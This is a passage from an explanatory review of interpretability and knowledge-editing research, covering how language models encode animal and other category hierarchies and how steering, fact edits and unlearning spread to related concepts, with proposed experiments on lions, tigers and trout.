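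The paper's appendix describes a test in which Gemma had to name the class, order and family of 26 animals. Gemma could not do this reliably and steering worked poorly, so the researchers left the test out of their main results. Even so, the features for an animal's class were generally among those for its order, which were generally among those for its family. Clustering the animals by how many features they shared produced a rough taxonomy, very accurate for classes but with notable mistakes for orders and families. Lions, tigers and house cats belong to one family, a level at which the clustering was less reliable. Because Gemma could not reliably name the categories, the taxonomy shows only that its activations reflect them, not that it can use them to answer.

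### Moving an animal to another category

The linear maps from child to parent that Sakata and colleagues estimated give a direction for each category, which allows a more direct test. To move an item from its old parent to a new one, they changed the hidden state *h* at the item's last token in every layer:

*h* ← *h* + β‖*h*‖(*v*(new parent) − *v*(old parent)).

Here β sets the strength of the change. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 56 percent of cases on average across the five hierarchies, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same length.

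For organisms alone, the success rate was 57 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but only 12 percent in Qwen3 14B, although the same directions identified the right parent for 76 percent of organisms in Qwen. So being able to read a category from a hidden state does not guarantee being able to use it to change the answer. The rates also depend on the prompt, since a different format raised Llama's rate for organisms to 80 percent. Directions from one hierarchy mostly failed to steer items in another, so what animals share with their categories is largely separate from what athletes share with theirs.

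The stricter test was whether changing a concept's parent also has the right effect on its grandparent. If researchers steer "dolphin" from the cetaceans to the primates, the model should still call it a mammal. If they steer it to a kind of bird, the model should call it a bird, even though they haven't added the direction for birds. Sakata and colleagues tested both cases, asking about the parent and the grandparent separately. The table gives the success rates for organisms, with about 50 items per model.

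| Model | Same grandparent: parent changes | Same grandparent: grandparent stays | New grandparent: parent changes | New grandparent: grandparent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Llama 3.1 8B passed nearly every time. In Qwen3 14B, the grandparent changed in 80 percent of cases but the parent changed in only 2 percent, so the change in the grandparent cannot have depended on a change in the parent. More likely, the direction for a kind of bird already contains a component for birds in general, which is enough to change the model's answer about the grandparent but not its answer about the parent. This fits the idea that a category's vector is a sum of steps, most of which it shares with its relatives.

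These interventions move one item up and down the hierarchy, so they do not test whether a change spreads between animals at the same level. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) comes a little closer by testing whether models extend a new property of one category to another, such as from birds to sparrows. The models did this more often when the two categories were both taxonomically related and highly similar. Category membership and similarity therefore seem to jointly influence these inferences, but this is still inheritance from a category to a member.

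### Facts that should follow and facts that should stay

Changing a fact in the weights should change some other facts and leave the rest alone. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested this in *TAXI* with false categories, many of them for animals. For example, they edited Llama-2 7B so that a cobra was a kind of dog, without mentioning any properties. Then they asked multiple-choice questions about properties that should change, such as barking, and properties that should stay the same because dogs and cobras share them. People who were told to imagine that the cobra was a dog answered the same questions.

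| Share of correct answers | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | – |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

After fine-tuning, the model nearly always named the new category, but its answers about the new properties were no better than guesses. Rank-one editing (ROME) did better, at about half the human score. The model also made limited use of the new category when the researchers left its weights alone and put the instruction to imagine in the prompt, scoring only 0.47. The editing methods therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

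Edits to facts about people and places spread more, often in unwanted ways. The RippleEdits benchmark measures how an edit affects related facts. If an edit changes an athlete's team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to compare five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed took the right new value, and 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same were lost. The loss rate is probably higher for facts the model knew, because the 64.7 percent figure counts facts the unedited model already got wrong as retained.

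Results on this benchmark vary widely with the set-up, though. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that don't affect a stored sample of other keys. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it disturbed 71 percent of the facts it should have preserved. But *SUIT* (2025) reports a perfect preservation score for AlphaEdit in a test of 100 edits to well-known subjects, compared with 0.07 for the older MEMIT. AlphaEdit's edits also always held under the subject's other names (an edit about cougars should also hold for pumas), while MEMIT's held in 13 percent of cases. Both methods scored only about 0.2 on facts that follow logically from the edit. Several scores in this test are exactly 0 or 1, which may mean that few questions counted towards them.

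Most of the facts in such benchmarks are logically connected to the edited subject in some way. But for related concepts such as lions and tigers, no rule determines which new facts about one should also hold for the other.

### Whether similarity predicts the spread

An edit to one matrix should affect other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited subject's key, after any correction for the other keys. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. For pairs of facts, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the two subjects before any edit, in one of the middle layers that causal tracing identifies. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. They did this for 1,000 pairs in each of three models, with five editing methods.

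Similarity predicted the spread well, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. The similarity of the two facts' gradients predicted it less well, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.69. Gradient similarity should determine the transfer when a small training step changes all the weights, but the editing methods make one large change to a few middle layers, which probably explains the weaker correlations.

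The correlations are high, but they may be lower in ordinary use. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of spread, which tends to raise a correlation. They also measured only the size of the change, not whether the new answer made sense. A high cosine similarity may reflect similar wording or a large component that all hidden states share, rather than related meanings. In their opening example, editing a political fact changes the model's answer about music.

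Huang and colleagues separated the spread that should happen from the spread that should not. Facts that should have stayed changed more often the closer their keys were to the edited one. Facts that should have followed did best at moderate closeness, and very close keys could make them worse when the right answers differed. The reason is partly mathematical. If the edited matrix *W*′ turns the keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ into the values *v*₁ and *v*₂, then

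‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖ ≤ ‖*W*′‖ · ‖*k*₁ − *k*₂‖,

where ‖*W*′‖ is the most that the matrix stretches any vector. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values must be 2 apart, the matrix has to stretch some direction by a factor of at least 20, which is likely to disturb other facts. By the same reasoning, it should be harder to teach a model something about lions that is false of tigers than something false of trout. Huang and colleagues observed these patterns in existing facts without varying the closeness themselves, so other differences between the facts could explain them.

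Fine-tuning to remove knowledge also has its largest side effects on closely related topics. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods meant to make Llama 3 8B forget topics related to biological weapons. They wrote 352,961 questions about Wikipedia topics at various distances from the targets, using a separate embedding model to measure distance. Accuracy fell most for topics close to the target and recovered with distance, although two of the methods also did lasting damage to distant topics.

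However, performance fell far less on even the closest topics than on the original questions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. Each of the two methods they tried on several models also produced nearly the same curve on every model. How far a change spreads therefore depends a lot on the method, so the spread from a single method is a poor measure of how much two concepts share. But the models were trained on broadly similar text and may have arranged the topics in much the same way, which could also explain the similar curves.

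### Edits that distort a whole family

Changing one concept can also affect related concepts by moving their representations. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), using a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 invented entities. Three rings each arranged all the entities in a different random order, and the model learned facts such as which entity was two places clockwise in the first ring. Its hidden states came to reflect the rings. The researchers then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one to four places away from it.

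They measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

*R* = ‖*D*(after) − *D*(before)‖ / ‖*D*(before)‖.

*D* is the table of distances, and ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an edit doubled every distance, *R* would be 1. The table shows the effect on relations in a ring that the edit did not concern and that the method was meant to protect.

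| Places between old and new answer | Distortion *R* | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2 |
| 2 | 20.8 | −67 |
| 3 | 25.3 | −75 |
| 4 | 27.3 | −75 |

Across edits that corrected the model's mistakes, accuracy also fell as distortion rose (*r*² = 0.905). So a single edit can disturb the representations of entities that are not part of the edit, and it does more harm when the new answer is further from the old one. But an *R* above 20 means the distances became many times larger, which looks like a general breakdown rather than a fact spreading to its closest relatives. Every entity also belonged to all three rings, so the experiment had no unrelated entities for comparison. Nishi and colleagues did not report whether an edited entity's neighbours moved more than entities on the far side of the ring.

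A test on Llama 3 8B gave milder results. Nishi and colleagues made 36 edits to statements about the order of the months, such as which month comes eight months after January, replacing each correct answer with one that was off by one, two or three months. As the errors grew, the circle of months in the model's hidden states became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They also report preliminary signs of the same effect in a tree of countries and cities. The tree is closer to the case of the big cats, where an edit might move the lion's representation away from those of the other big cats.

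### The missing experiment on big cats

The prediction that changes spread to similar concepts is broadly right, since the spread tends to be larger for facts with similar hidden states and for topics with similar content. But edits often fail to change facts that logically follow from them, and often alter facts that should stay the same. In none of these studies did researchers compare related animals by teaching a model a new fact about lions and measuring how much the model also applied it to tigers, house cats and trout.

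In Meng and colleagues' tests of ROME, ordinary fine-tuning on a false statement about one subject often changed the answers for similar subjects too, while ROME hardly changed them. The fine-tuning result hints that changing one concept can change its relatives, but fine-tuning might have changed the answers for any subject in a sentence of that form.

The questions in *TAXI* could serve as a first test, because the benchmark has four animals in each category. After editing a model to classify the cobra as a dog, researchers could check whether it has also started saying that the other snakes bark. A better experiment would use an invented property with no obvious link to any category, such as humming before rain. Researchers would fine-tune a model on varied sentences saying that lions do this, then ask it about tigers, house cats, trout and trucks in identical wording. If the model stores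 the fact in shared features, the effect should weaken in that order, as it did in the earlier five-coordinate example.

The researchers could test whether the shared component is responsible by repeating the training with the direction for cats removed from the hidden state at "lion". If the model still learned the fact about lions but no longer extended it to tigers, the shared component would be responsible for the transfer. If the model still extended the fact to tigers, the transfer would have to depend on something else, such as the wording of the sentences or features the two animals share besides being cats.
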